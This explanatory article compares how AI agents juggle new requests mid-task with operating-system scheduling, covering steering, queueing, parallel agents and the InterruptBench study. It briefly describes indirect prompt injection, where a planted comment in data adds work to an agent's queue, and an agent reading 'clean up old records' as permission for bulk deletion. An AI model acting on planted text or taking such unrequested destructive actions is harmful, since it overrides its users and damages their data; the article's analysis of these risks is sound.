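# How AI agents manage several tasks when new goals arrive while they are running

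## Agents that receive new goals before the old ones are finished

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out and looking at the result. In most agents today, a large language model, a program that reads and produces text, chooses the actions. Agents usually handle one request at a time, but an agent that works for hours or stays switched on will often receive a second request before it has finished the first. It then has to divide its effort between the two, and the people who rely on it need some idea of how it will do so.

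Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a billing program that prints the wrong dates on invoices. Forty minutes later, the agent has read the code, decided that the fault lies in the stored records, and converted about half of them to a new date format. The developer then writes, "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Thursday," and a few minutes later adds, "On the invoices, leave the records alone and just fix the printing." The agent now has a flight to book, a repair method its user has ruled out, and a database with two date formats. The billing program might run on the mixed records while the agent books the flight, or the last seat might sell while the agent works on the repair. The developer would also have liked to know, before sending each message, how it would affect the work under way.

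### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Around it sits the harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model its input, runs the actions it asks for and keeps the records. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, describe the cycle that model and harness go through, based on the harness they build at the company Corvic AI. In the billing repair it runs like this:

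1. The harness sends the model the context, which is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next action: standing instructions, the developer's request, and the results of the work so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a request for one action, such as opening the file that formats dates. (It may ask for several at once.)
3. The harness runs the tool call.
4. The harness adds the result to the end of the context and goes back to step 1.

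The loop ends when the model replies with an answer and no further tool calls. A turn is the work from an input to the point where the agent stops and waits. It may contain a single tool call or several hundred.

On each pass, the model therefore has only the context to work from. Any information about the agent's half-finished repair is either in the context or in the changed files and converted records, which the agent can inspect. A new message, such as the request for a flight, has no effect until the harness adds it to the context. The harness may do this during the current turn (steering) or only after the turn has ended (queueing).

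Present agents commonly handle one thing at a time, whereas people can hear the phone while they are typing. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trace this difference to how developers built and trained language models, using sequences and conversations in which each side waits for the other. Voice assistants, robots and programs that monitor computer systems all need to take in new input while they are still thinking, and engineers have so far built a separate arrangement for each. Yakushev and colleagues tried a general one, in which software runs several streams of a model's text at the same time and lets each stream read the others as they grow. One stream can then watch for events while another reasons. Models from the Qwen family could work like this on live video, videogames and system monitoring without any special training, so agents do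 not have to handle one thing at a time. Letting the models design their own streams was not yet reliable.

A goal is a state of affairs that the agent should bring about, such as invoices with correct dates. A task is the work the agent does to achieve a goal, such as reading code, editing it, and running tests. An intention is a goal the agent has committed itself to, together with the plan it is following. The emphasis on commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who used it to distinguish what someone intends from what they merely want. When the developer's message about Lisbon arrives, the agent has a new goal but no intention yet. It might book the flight, put it off, or ask which airport to use. In an agent built on a language model, the commitment may be only a line in the context, such as "next, convert the remaining records".

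The agent could also hand the flight to a subagent, a second agent with its own context that takes over part of the work. In the most common design, as Hunt and colleagues explain, the main agent calls a subagent exactly as it would call any other tool and waits for it to return. The wait does no harm when the job takes five seconds, but when it takes an afternoon, the developer has no agent to talk to in the meantime.

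### How a computer shares its processor

Computers have long had a problem that looks much the same, because many programs have to share one processor. They solve it with time slicing, in which each program gets the processor for a short period in turn.

A process is a running program together with the memory it is using. A processor core runs one process at a time. Its registers, a small set of storage slots, hold the numbers it is working on and the address of the next instruction. If each process ran until it stopped on its own, a badly written one could occupy the core forever. To prevent this, a hardware clock sends a signal called a timer interrupt at short intervals, which forces the core to stop and run part of the operating system. That code copies the registers into memory, and the operating system's scheduler picks which process to run next. The operating system then completes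 the exchange, called a context switch, by loading that process's saved registers into the core, which resumes at the instruction where the process had stopped.

When three busy programs share a processor in slices of ten milliseconds, each gets about 33 slices a second, so all three seem to the user to run at once. Suspending programs this way, without their cooperation, is called preemption. A process can continue where it left off however many times it is preempted, because its registers hold the same values when it resumes as when it was suspended.

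Processes also have separate memory. The processor translates every memory address a process uses, and the operating system sets up the translation so that ordinary processes reach only their own memory and any areas they deliberately share. A spreadsheet therefore cannot overwrite the numbers in a payroll program. The two can still interfere with each other through something outside that memory, such as a file they both write to, and programmers have to guard against that by other means.

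The word "context" can be misleading here because in a context switch it means registers and the rest of a process's saved state, while for an agent it means text. Hunt and colleagues compare an agent's turn to a time slice and its written history to saved registers, but they also list where the comparison fails. For example, the operating system restores registers exactly, while a language model has to read its history and interpret it afresh.

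### Always-on agents and longer tasks

In the late summer of 2026, three companies released agents that run continuously, for the general public or for office workers: SpaceXAI's Grok Bot in August, Meta's Muse on September 8, and OpenAI's Dots on September 29. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) reports that each Muse or Dots agent has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI first offered Dots on a plan costing $100 a month. In December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 and to users in Europe, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

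These products receive work from several sources. A user can reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, or call it by voice. A dot can also start work without a request. In an example from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent*, a software bug alert appears in Slack and the dot begins investigating it. Another dot found that its user had never sent an invoice to a publication, drew one up, and submitted it once the user approved. According to Tom's Guide, each user had one main dot at launch, so the bug, the invoice and any new requests from the user would all have gone to the same agent. It can pass tasks on to subagents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse* (2026), but it still has to decide which ones.

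Much of this work also includes long waits. Muse and Dots both ask the user for approval before doing anything consequential, and the user may be in a meeting. Hunt and colleagues give examples from the kind of work their customers do: twenty minutes to load three months of customer records, an hour to copy a documentation website, a nightly job that finishes at 3am, and a review by someone who is asleep. During each of these waits, the agent has nothing to do on the open task, and a new request may arrive.

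The tasks themselves have grown longer too. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures this with a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

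A time horizon refers to how long tasks take a skilled person, not how long an agent can keep running. An agent may finish a ten-hour task far sooner, or may spend most of a day waiting for tests. A horizon also doesn't carry over to every kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the October estimate was 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of infrastructure code. OpenAI and METR count different things, but OpenAI's figures are a reason not to assume that a time horizon applies to every office job of that length.

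The chance that a new request interrupts a task depends on how long the task stays open, including any time spent waiting. If requests arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per hour and a task stays open for *T* hours, the chance that at least one arrives before the task is done is 1 − e^(−*rT*). For a user who sends a request every two hours on average (*r* = 0.5), that chance is about 4% for a task open for five minutes and about 95% for one open for six hours. Real messages come in bursts and stop at night, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the same user is still far more likely to interrupt the longer task.

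### A list of tasks, a correction and an unrelated request

"Handling several tasks" covers situations that make quite different demands on an agent, and it helps to keep them apart from the start.

If the developer hands over every task at once, such as fixing the invoices, booking the flight and answering two emails, the agent can read the whole list before it starts. It can book the flight first because seats sell out, or find the cause of the billing fault in one of the emails. Choosing an order takes some thought, but it doesn't interrupt any work because no task is half done yet.

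The message about leaving the records alone is new information about a current task. The developer still wants correct invoices but has ruled out changing the records to get them, so the agent's plan is wrong, and so is some of the work it has already done. Each record the agent converts before it processes the message is one more to convert back. The agent may also need to do work that the message doesn't mention, such as restoring the half of the database it has already changed.

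The Lisbon flight is a new goal unrelated to the repair, so the repair is still valid. The agent has to judge whether the flight can wait and, if it can't, when it can safely stop the repair.

An agent can go wrong by confusing a correction with a separate job. If it queues the correction as a new job, it will finish converting the records before it reads that it shouldn't have converted them. If it treats the flight as a revision of its instructions, it may never return to the repair. Some coding assistants have the user make the distinction. Yakushev and colleagues mention that such tools now offer one feature for changing a request that is already running and another for asking a side question, which should be answered without changing the work.

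In other cases, the agent has to work out from the wording which task a message concerns, and the wording may be ambiguous. "Make it Friday instead" could refer to the flight or to the repair deadline. "I need to be in Lisbon before the new invoices go out" both starts a new task and changes the timing of the old one. Alerts from a monitoring system are even harder to interpret because no person has decided which task they concern. A bug report that arrives during the billing repair might describe an unrelated fault, or it might describe damage that the agent's own half-finished conversion is causing.

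A test that gives an agent ten tasks at the start measures how well it orders and completes a list. It provides little evidence of how the agent would handle an eleventh task that arrives while the fourth is half finished, and even less of how it would handle a message that makes its plan for the fourth task wrong.

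## How a running agent differs from a time-sliced operating system

An operating system can share a processor among programs without information about what they are for. It gives a payroll program and a chess game time slices in the same way, and neither program's job changes because the other is running. An agent that receives a second goal has to read both goals, because the new one may change what the old one requires.

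Suppose the agent has converted half of the billing records when the developer writes, "Send the March invoices to the accountant by noon." This apparently short job depends on the conversion, because the invoices come from the records, which are now in two date formats. The agent can't rely on the records until it finishes the conversion or undoes it, so it now has to do one or the other before noon. An operating system running the two jobs as ordinary programs would alternate between them, and the accountant might receive invoices with mixed date formats.

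The two systems differ in six respects:

| Property | Time-sliced operating system | Running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | A process | A goal and the half-finished task that serves it |
| Who picks what runs next | Trusted code with a fixed policy | The model, from everything in its context |
| Saved state | Exact copies of the registers, with memory left in place | Text that the model has to read again |
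| When a switch can happen | Between almost any two instructions | Usually between tool calls |
| Length of a job | Unknown, but each slice has a limit | Unknown, and a single step may be long |
| Separation between jobs | Separate memory | Often one context and one set of files and accounts |

### Processes and goals

An operating system records what a process is executing and which resources it uses, but not its purpose. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a design proposal without experiments, argues that operating systems schedule progress through instructions, whereas an agent needs a scheduler that tracks progress towards a goal.

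The two measures can differ widely. An agent waiting for the developer to approve a payment looks like an idle process, although the approval may be the only thing holding up the goal. An agent whose language model runs on another company's computers also looks nearly idle, even while it runs up a large bill. Sharma and Shah therefore propose a scheduler that allocates "reasoning slices" for the model's thinking separately from "execution slices" for tool calls, and records progress as it goes.

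Progress towards a goal, however, is much harder to measure than the number of instructions a program has run. The agent had converted about half of the records when the developer told it to leave them alone. It was halfway through its plan, but by the developer's standard, someone would now have to reverse the work it had done.

### Who decides what runs next

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with operating systems one mechanism at a time. (Ring 0 is the processor mode with full privileges, in which the core of an operating system runs.) They took 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in the documentation and source code of agent products and in the research literature. Because the list came from textbooks, it could also reveal mechanisms that agents lack.

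Only 11 of the 116 mechanisms carried over to agents essentially intact, including basic file reading. Li and colleagues found no counterpart for 65, including per-task memory limits and transactions, which let a system undo a group of changes together. Another 26 exist in agents, but their protection depends on the model following an instruction or on an incomplete check. Fourteen work differently enough in agents that the usual reasoning about them no longer applies. Nine entries involve a problem with no operating-system equivalent. Some entries have more than one label, so the figures add up to 125.

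Most of the missing mechanisms are security protections, so the figure of 65 doesn't measure how badly agents share their time. Li and colleagues based 84 of the 116 verdicts on their own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms experimentally on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sixteen of the verdicts on these mechanisms held, seven needed a more precise description, and two changed from "missing" to "present but poorly protected". The map leaves out the model and its context, which it treats as the processor, so it doesn't cover how well an agent understands a goal.

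The map's scheduling entries are the most relevant to an agent with several goals. They include no counterpart to the time slice, and priority exists only as emphasis in the prompt unless a developer builds a priority queue into the harness. The scheduling policy differs most. In an operating system, trusted code picks the next process by a set rule, whereas in an agent, the model picks the next action based on everything it has read, including web pages, files and tool results.

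Text from outside can add work to an agent's queue. While converting records, an agent might read a customer's comment that says, "Please resend all of last year's invoices." The developer did not ask for that, but the request reaches the model in the same context as the developer's messages, and the model may act on it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when someone plants the text on purpose. Li and colleagues argue that only a check outside the model can reliably prevent the harm.

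A sentence in a document can change which goal an agent works on next, so a user who knows every instruction they gave still can't be sure what the agent will do. Ordinary software, such as a web server, also takes in work from strangers, and each request uses processor time. But a request can't change the rule the operating system uses to choose between the web server and another program, such as payroll.

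### Waking, resuming and interrupting

The Agent Board, built by Hunt and colleagues at Corvic AI, is a shared table where agents post tasks and wait for updates on them. Its designers describe it as an operating-system scheduler for agents, but say it differs from one in three ways: how a waiting agent wakes, how it resumes its saved work, and when something new can interrupt it.

When an ordinary process waits for a disk, it sleeps in a queue tied to that request. Once the disk responds, the operating system wakes exactly the processes in that queue. An agent on the board instead describes in prose what it is waiting for, such as "waiting for the customer records to load; if the load fails, try a smaller batch". When a job finishes, an agent called the Board Keeper reads the waiting tasks and judges which of them the event concerns. Agents can therefore wait for conditions that no programmer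 defined in advance. But the Board Keeper can misjudge, and in a simulated trial it missed a few of the tasks it should have woken.

Writing wait conditions in prose also makes deadlocks hard to find. In a deadlock, two agents each wait for something that only the other can provide, so neither can proceed. If every wait condition is exact, software can draw a graph of which agents are waiting for which and search it for a cycle, but it can't draw that graph from free text. Hunt and colleagues have no mechanism that solves this, and they leave reliable detection by the Board Keeper to future work. For now, the Board Keeper or a person looking at the board may notice the cycle.

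Resuming saved work is similarly inexact, because the model has to reinterpret its history and any note the agent left in the task, and it may act differently as a result. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that the same input can lead an agent to act differently on each run, so engineers can't reproduce a failure simply by replaying what led to it. None of the five widely used agents that Li and colleagues examined has a documented way to suspend live work and resume it later, though their checkpoints restore earlier code and conversation.

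Rereading also makes each switch take a lot of computation. An operating system switches processes in microseconds. On the board, every wakeup requires a model call over the agent's history, so the designers try to avoid wakeups that would change nothing. An agent gets one notification even if a post matches several of its watches, and it gets none for its own posts. The Board Keeper also skips any task that already records the event. An agent that rotated among its goals every few seconds would spend much of its effort rereading to see where it left off.

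The board has no equivalent of an operating system's timer interrupt. A notification that arrives during a turn takes effect only after the tool calls already running have finished. The turn then ends, and the next one continues from the work already done. The delay is negligible if the tool call converts one record, but if it converts ten thousand in one command, the developer's message "leave the records alone" has no effect until all of them are converted.

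This limit comes from the harness, not the language model. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes tests that interrupt a model while it is reasoning. Some interruptions force the model to answer at once. Others change the task, for instance by altering a programming problem's starter code, changing the permitted range of a variable or adding a constraint. So a harness can provide new information while the model is still deciding what to do.

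Interrupting an agent's action is more dangerous than interrupting its reasoning. The agent can discard unfinished reasoning without affecting anyone, but if it is stopped partway through a bulk mailing, it can't recall the emails already sent. Li and colleagues note that an agent's interrupted action isn't guaranteed to be safe to resume, so the agent might send the same email twice. Waiting for the tool call to finish avoids some of these accidents but adds a delay that depends on the tool.

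### How long a job takes

Steinder and Franke also list running time as a difference. Engineers who build software for brakes or aircraft can work out the longest time a small program could take, because they can examine all its instructions. They can't do this for an agent, because the number of model calls depends on what the agent judges, as it runs, still needs to be done. If it keeps revising its plan without making progress, which Steinder and Franke call a reasoning loop, there is no upper limit on how long it runs.

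In experiments, the number of tokens an agent uses on the same task can vary widely. Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write text, so counting them shows how much work the model did. The count is an imperfect guide to time, because an agent uses no tokens while it waits for a tool. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared four runs of an agent on each of a set of coding problems. On the same problem, the highest token count was generally about twice the lowest. In the runs that used more tokens, the agent often viewed and edited the same file repeatedly. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *TokenCast* that token use on one task can vary by more than a factor of ten.

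Ouyang and colleagues also tried to forecast the total. They collected 11,712 runs, covering 240 tasks and six models, and compared several forecasting methods. In one method, the agent inspected the task before starting and gave a range that was meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time. On tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly, the range contained the true cost only 52.7% of the time. Their own method, which learns from past runs, reached 82.0%.

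Forecasting is hard at the start because most of the work doesn't exist yet. An agent's request to the model at its tenth step depends on the results of the first nine. Forecasts become more useful once some steps have produced results. Before a task began, the *TokenCast* method was on average slightly less accurate than the best rival in each comparison. After model calls had been completed, its average error in predicting the remaining cost was 27.8% smaller than the best rival's. A harness could therefore give the developer a better estimate forty minutes into the billing repair than at the beginning.

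Operating systems can't predict how long an ordinary program will run, and a web browser may stay open for weeks, so unpredictable length alone doesn't set agents apart. An operating system doesn't need to predict this, because a timer takes the processor back after a few milliseconds. Because each slice is short, the length of the whole job hardly matters to the other programs.

An agent usually has no such time slice, and nobody can say at the outset whether the repair will be finished by noon. If the harness holds the developer's noon request until the repair is done, nobody can say when the invoices will be done either. The harness can cap the number of model calls, the tokens or the hours, and Steinder and Franke recommend limits of this kind. A cap guarantees that the run will end, but it can end with only half the records converted.

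### The two schedulers

The comparison with time slicing works well one level below the agent, where the language model runs as a long calculation on a processor. Software can split that calculation into very small pieces.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent.xpu*, did this for agents on personal computers. Their system gives requests from a waiting user precedence over background work, such as an agent that studies code changes as they come in. Much of a model's work happens in an initial stage called prefill, in which it processes all its input text before producing the first token of a reply. A background task with a long context could make the user wait for that whole stage to finish. Agent.xpu avoids this as follows:

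1. It divides the prefill into short steps, each of which takes less than 100 milliseconds.
2. When a user's request arrives, it lets the current step finish.
3. It leaves the intermediate results where they are in memory and records which steps remain.
4. It runs the user's request.
5. It later continues the background calculation from the same intermediate results.

On a laptop-class Intel chip running a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, users' requests finished with 4.6 times less delay than on existing software. Wei and colleagues assumed that only one user request would be active at a time, so the result is little evidence of how a busy server would perform. It does show that a system can preempt a model's calculations quickly and exactly.

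The Agent.xpu scheduler receives a tag marking each request as urgent or background, but no information about the larger task the request belongs to. Like an operating system, it has almost no information about the work and needs no more, because stopping one calculation to run another doesn't change the answer that either should give.

A running agent therefore depends on two schedulers. The lower one divides computing time among calculations. The upper one, made up of the harness and the model's choices, decides which goal the agent pursues. When the noon request arrives, the lower scheduler could pause the repair's calculations within a tenth of a second and later resume them without losing anything, but the records would still be in two formats.

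The upper scheduler can't safely interrupt the repair at an arbitrary point. It has to wait for a safe stopping point, such as the end of a batch that leaves the database consistent, and there may not be one for another twenty minutes. A supplier's claim that its agent system has fast preemption may therefore apply only to the lower scheduler. In that case, a user would get a prompt reply but still not know what will happen to the work in progress.

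### What understanding adds

Some operating-system researchers regard the scheduler's lack of understanding of the programs it runs as a fault. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) argues that Linux performs worse than it could because its scheduler applies one general policy to programs with very different needs. *MorphSched* (2026) uses language-model agents to write a scheduler for a particular workload. It measures how the workload runs under the standard Linux scheduler, generates a replacement, then compiles and verifies the replacement before loading it.

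*An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong when an operating system lacks information about the purpose of the requests it receives. Software on Linux commonly starts a new program with two requests, one to duplicate the current process and another to replace the duplicate with the new program. Linux handles these requests independently and has no information that together they are meant to start a program. It therefore copies the current process's memory arrangements for the first request, then discards the copy for the second. In the paper's measurements, this copying took about 79% of the time spent on the first request.

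Wang and colleagues built IntentOS, a version of Linux that accepts programs' requests in plain language. A language model then assembles a plan from small operating-system operations. In one test, this cut the delay in creating processes by up to 17.55%. But the model may need tens of seconds or minutes to produce a plan, while an ordinary request to the operating system takes microseconds to milliseconds. IntentOS therefore stores its plans and reuses them without running the model again. Each operation also has its own safety checks, so the system's safety doesn't depend on the model being right.

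These projects support the contrast with agents. Ordinary Linux starts the new program correctly but takes somewhat longer than necessary. Understanding speeds up a system that already works, and the designers can avoid running the language model while a program is waiting.

When an agent misunderstands what the user wants, its result is wrong. Steinder and Franke give the example of an agent that takes "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found misunderstandings in interrupted agents too. It tested six language models on long website tasks in which the user added to a request, revised it or withdrew part of it midway. Even capable agents often continued on assumptions that the new message had made false. Others failed to reconcile what they had already done on the website with what the user now wanted. A scheduler could not have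 prevented these errors by giving the new message more computing time.

Those interruptions all concerned the task already under way, so the experiment doesn't show that every new goal causes trouble. The flight to Lisbon may well have no bearing on the invoices, in which case an agent could alternate between the two, or give one to a subagent, much as an operating system would. But someone first has to establish that the goals are independent. "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Thursday" and "Send the March invoices to the accountant by noon" have the same form, and an agent has to understand both to see that the second depends on the repair.

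### Interference through shared files

A sceptic could reply that ordinary programs also interfere with one another through shared files, so agents only have a more severe form of the same problem.

Much of the damage comes from faults that also occur in operating systems. Li and colleagues class several agent failures as familiar operating-system problems under new names. One is the stale edit, in which a program reads a file, another program changes it, and the first then writes back a version based on what it read. In ordinary software, the gap between reading and writing may be a few milliseconds, while an agent may read a file, work on something else for an hour and then write to it. The fault is the same despite the longer gap, and the same remedies, such as locks and version checks, help prevent lost updates.

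Those remedies don't prevent every conflict. Steinder and Franke imagine two agents that share a memory, where one writes "forecast: increasing" and the other "forecast: decreasing". A database can ensure that each entry is complete and that neither overwrites the other, but it would still store both, because the contradiction lies in what the words mean. Ordinary programs can contradict each other too, as when two accounting systems apply different tax rates. Programmers can write a rule against a contradiction they foresee, but an agent receives goals that nobody has compared before.

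A lock on the billing database would stop the agent from sending invoices while the conversion was half done. This would prevent the mixture of dates, but it might also delay the invoices until two in the afternoon. The agent would still have to decide whether to hurry the conversion, undo it, convert only the March records or ask the accountant for more time, and the right choice depends on why the developer wants the invoices by noon.

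With ordinary programs, people make that kind of decision. An administrator who knows what both programs are for schedules the conversion overnight, when nobody is sending invoices, so the operating system doesn't need to know what either program is for. An agent that accepts new goals while it is running has to make some of these decisions itself, in the middle of its work.

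## How a new message enters, changes or stops a running task

Suppose the billing repair began at nine o'clock. At 9:44 the agent starts a six-minute command that converts a batch of records. At 9:45 the developer sends the correction, "On the invoices, leave the records alone and just fix the printing." If nothing interrupts it, the agent will convert all the remaining records and end its turn at 10:20.

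A harness can handle the correction in four ways. It can use the message to steer the current turn, queue it for the next turn, or cancel the current turn and start a new one that includes it. It can also let the current turn continue and send the message to a second agent, which runs in parallel with its own context.

| Route | When a model first reads the correction | State of the records at that moment |
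|---|---|---|
| Steering | 9:50, when the command ends | One more batch converted |
| Queueing | 10:20, when the turn ends | All converted |
| Cancel and restart | Shortly after 9:45 | One batch cut off partway |
| Parallel run | Shortly after 9:45, but only in the second agent | The first agent is still converting |

With steering, the agent converts one more batch before it reads the developer's correction, and with queueing it converts the rest of the database first. Cancelling gets the correction to the right agent soonest, though it may leave a batch only partly converted to the new date format. A parallel run delivers the correction just as quickly but to the wrong agent, a second one that could start fixing the printing while the first kept converting records.

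A parallel run is the best choice for the flight to Lisbon because a second agent can look for seats while the repair continues. Queueing would delay the search until 10:20, and the last seat may have sold by then. Cancelling would abandon a repair that the developer still wants.

### Steering

GitHub describes steering and queueing in the documentation for its Copilot SDK, a kit for building software around the company's coding agent. A program that sends a message to a busy agent marks the message "immediate" to steer or "enqueue" to queue. The harness holds an immediate message until just before it next calls the model, then adds it to the conversation as a new user message. If the model has already committed to a tool call, the harness lets that call finish first. The message is added within the same turn, so the agent keeps the work it has done so far.

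Even "immediate" delivery waits for the current pass through the agent loop to finish. A message that arrives while a command is running waits for that command, and one that arrives while the model is still writing the request for a command waits for both the request and the command.

Long passes affect this delay more than their number suggests. Suppose an agent makes ten passes, nine lasting ten seconds and one lasting ten minutes. The long pass takes up 600 of the 690 seconds, so about 87% of messages sent at random moments arrive during it. The average wait is about four minutes and twenty seconds, even though the average pass lasts only 69 seconds. In general, if a pass lasts *S* seconds, the average wait is E[*S*²] / (2E[*S*]), and squaring makes long passes count disproportionately. Splitting one long command into small batches therefore shortens the average wait more than speeding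 up all the short commands.

If the agent finishes its turn before the harness delivers a steering message, the Copilot SDK moves the message to the front of the queue, where it starts the next turn. The delay can change what the agent needs to do. When the developer writes "leave the records alone" at 9:50, the agent should stop converting them, but by 10:20 it has converted them all and has to infer that it should change them back. GitHub advises programmers to show users when a message has moved to the queue.

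The same documentation warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and that long messages may confuse the agent. The documentation gives no measurements to support this. For a large change of direction, it suggests aborting the turn and starting over.

### Queues and what the Enter key does

The Copilot SDK processes queued messages in the order they arrived and gives each one a full turn. Queueing is the default, and GitHub recommends it for most messages because it is predictable and doesn't risk disturbing work in progress. Steering is for an agent that is doing, or about to do, the wrong thing.

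Replit, whose agent builds software from a user's description, made the opposite choice, so a follow-up message steers the agent by default. Users can change the default to queuing, with separate settings for conversations and projects, but in design mode follow-ups always steer. Pressing Ctrl+Enter (Cmd+Enter on a Mac) reverses the user's setting for a single message.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and a command-line agent, gives the key a third meaning. In *Conversation has no steering only interrupt*, a bug report on the company's forum, a user complains that the command-line agent abandons an unfinished request when they add another. A reply on the company's behalf confirmed that this was a known limitation. The tool had a queue, but when the agent reached a queued message, it still switched to it and abandoned what it had been doing. The reply suggested waiting for the turn to end,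 putting both jobs in the first message, or using an editor feature that gives parallel tasks to subagents.

Pressing Enter while an agent is working can thus change the current task, add another after it, or end it. Someone used to one product may lose half an hour of work in another by typing "and also update the price list". The rule is documented in each case, but users can predict the result only if they know the rule and which setting is active.

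The rule is easier to work with when users can see the queue. Replit shows waiting messages in a drawer above the text box, where the user can edit, delete or reorder them, or press "Steer now" to move one into the current turn. The developer who queued the billing correction by mistake could use "Steer now" at 9:46. Replit's agent works through the queue automatically only while the user has the project editor connected on a computer or phone, so users can't queue a list of jobs, disconnect and expect the agent to finish them all.

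### Parallel runs

Voice assistants especially need to run tasks in parallel, since a person won't sit in silence while an agent spends ten minutes on a search. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (Deng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Alibaba in which a frontend agent talks to the user and a backend agent carries out longer tasks in its own context.

When the user asks for a long task, the frontend agent describes it in a tool call. The harness creates a record for the task, returns an identifier immediately, and lets the conversation continue while the backend agent works. The record holds the objective, the progress so far, any outputs, any question waiting for the user, and a status (queued, running, completed, failed or cancelled). If the user later asks how the task is going, the frontend agent can look up the record. The harness also holds finished results until a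 suitable moment in the conversation.

The handover is the weak point because the backend agent doesn't automatically receive the conversation. The frontend agent has to include every relevant condition in its description of the task. If the user said ten minutes earlier that they can't fly before noon, and the frontend agent leaves this out, the backend agent may follow the description correctly and still book the 7am flight.

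Deng and colleagues tested the arrangement on 134 cases from a car's voice assistant, 86 of them short requests and 48 tasks with several steps. The frontend agent alone completed 83 of the short requests but only 14 of the longer tasks. When everything went to the backend, the system completed 71 short requests and 37 longer tasks. When the frontend agent could choose whether to delegate, the system completed 84 short requests and 38 longer tasks. On a separate set of requests that every arrangement completed, short requests took an average of 1.6 seconds when the frontend agent could choose and 4.3 seconds when everything was delegated.

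These results support having both a quick route and a slow one. The comparison measured whether requests succeeded and how fast, but not what happened when a user changed a delegated task halfway through, so it provides little evidence about interruptions. Deng and colleagues list conversation during a running task as future work. The two agents can also interfere with each other through shared files when they run in parallel.

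### Additions, revisions and retractions

Delivering a message promptly doesn't ensure that the agent will act on it correctly. The website tests in *When Users Change Their Mind*, published in April 2026 as a benchmark called InterruptBench, cover three kinds of change to a request:

- An addition supplies a detail that the original request lacked, such as "only the invoices for German customers".
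- A revision corrects a detail that was wrong, such as "I meant the March invoices, not the May ones".
- A retraction removes a condition, such as "it doesn't matter whether they've been paid".

Additions, revisions and retractions require different work from the agent. After an addition, it may be able to keep most of its results and narrow them down. After a revision, it has to find everything that depended on the wrong detail. After a retraction, it may have to reconsider options it had ruled out, although sometimes the result that met the stricter request also meets the looser one.

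The researchers started with 165 human-checked tasks set on working copies of five kinds of website: a discussion forum, a code-hosting service, a shop, shop-management software and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task as an incomplete, mistaken or overly strict request, followed by a message that fixed it. Together, the two had to mean the same as the original task, so that the original answer could still be used for grading. The message also had to be necessary to reach that answer, and the researchers reviewed every case by hand.

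In each test, an agent first worked on the faulty request from start to finish, and the researchers counted its actions, such as clicks and typed entries. They then replayed the run up to a fixed proportion of that count, 60% by default, inserted the user's message, and let the agent continue. If the agent had taken twenty actions, the message would arrive after the twelfth. This is steering, as the term is used here, because the agent keeps the same history and the website stays as the agent left it.

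The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within *k* further actions:

SR(*k*) = (number of tasks with τ ≤ *k*) / 165

Here τ is the number of actions the agent takes between receiving the message and succeeding. For comparison, the researchers also used the corrected request to score the uninterrupted runs, in which the agent never received the message. The table gives the results for additions.

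| Model | Success without the message | Success within 30 actions of the message | Average extra output tokens | Tasks that succeeded only without the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | about 55% | 138 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | about 44% | 671 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | about 38% | 1,699 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | about 30% | 186 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | about 26% | 38 | 2 |
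| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | about 23% | 89 | 5 |

Every model did much better with the message than without it, so all of them used the new information at least some of the time. Most successes came early. Claude Opus 4.5 reached a success rate of about 50% after ten actions and gained only five percentage points from the next twenty. If an agent hasn't used a correction within its first ten or so actions, more time is unlikely to help.

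The gap between 55% and 100% doesn't measure the harm that interruptions do, because some of these web tasks are hard in any case. The uninterrupted agents lacked information they needed, so their results provide only a floor. There is no comparison with an agent that receives the complete, correct request at the start, so nobody can tell how many of the failures came from the interruption and how many from the task.

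The number of tasks completed without the new message depended heavily on the kind of change. With revisions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 89 of the 165 tasks after receiving the message and 4 without it, as expected of an agent pursuing the wrong month or product. With retractions, it completed 85 with the message and 50 without. An agent can often reach the right answer despite an unnecessary condition, so the main benefit of withdrawing the condition was speed, with the model's average run falling from about 20 actions to 12.

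### What an update costs and what it breaks

For additions, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but token use rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 44% more text per task, and the increase was largest, at around 2,600 extra tokens per task, in tasks it failed both with and without the message. Revisions and retractions reduced token use for most models because the correction often spared the agent a fruitless search.

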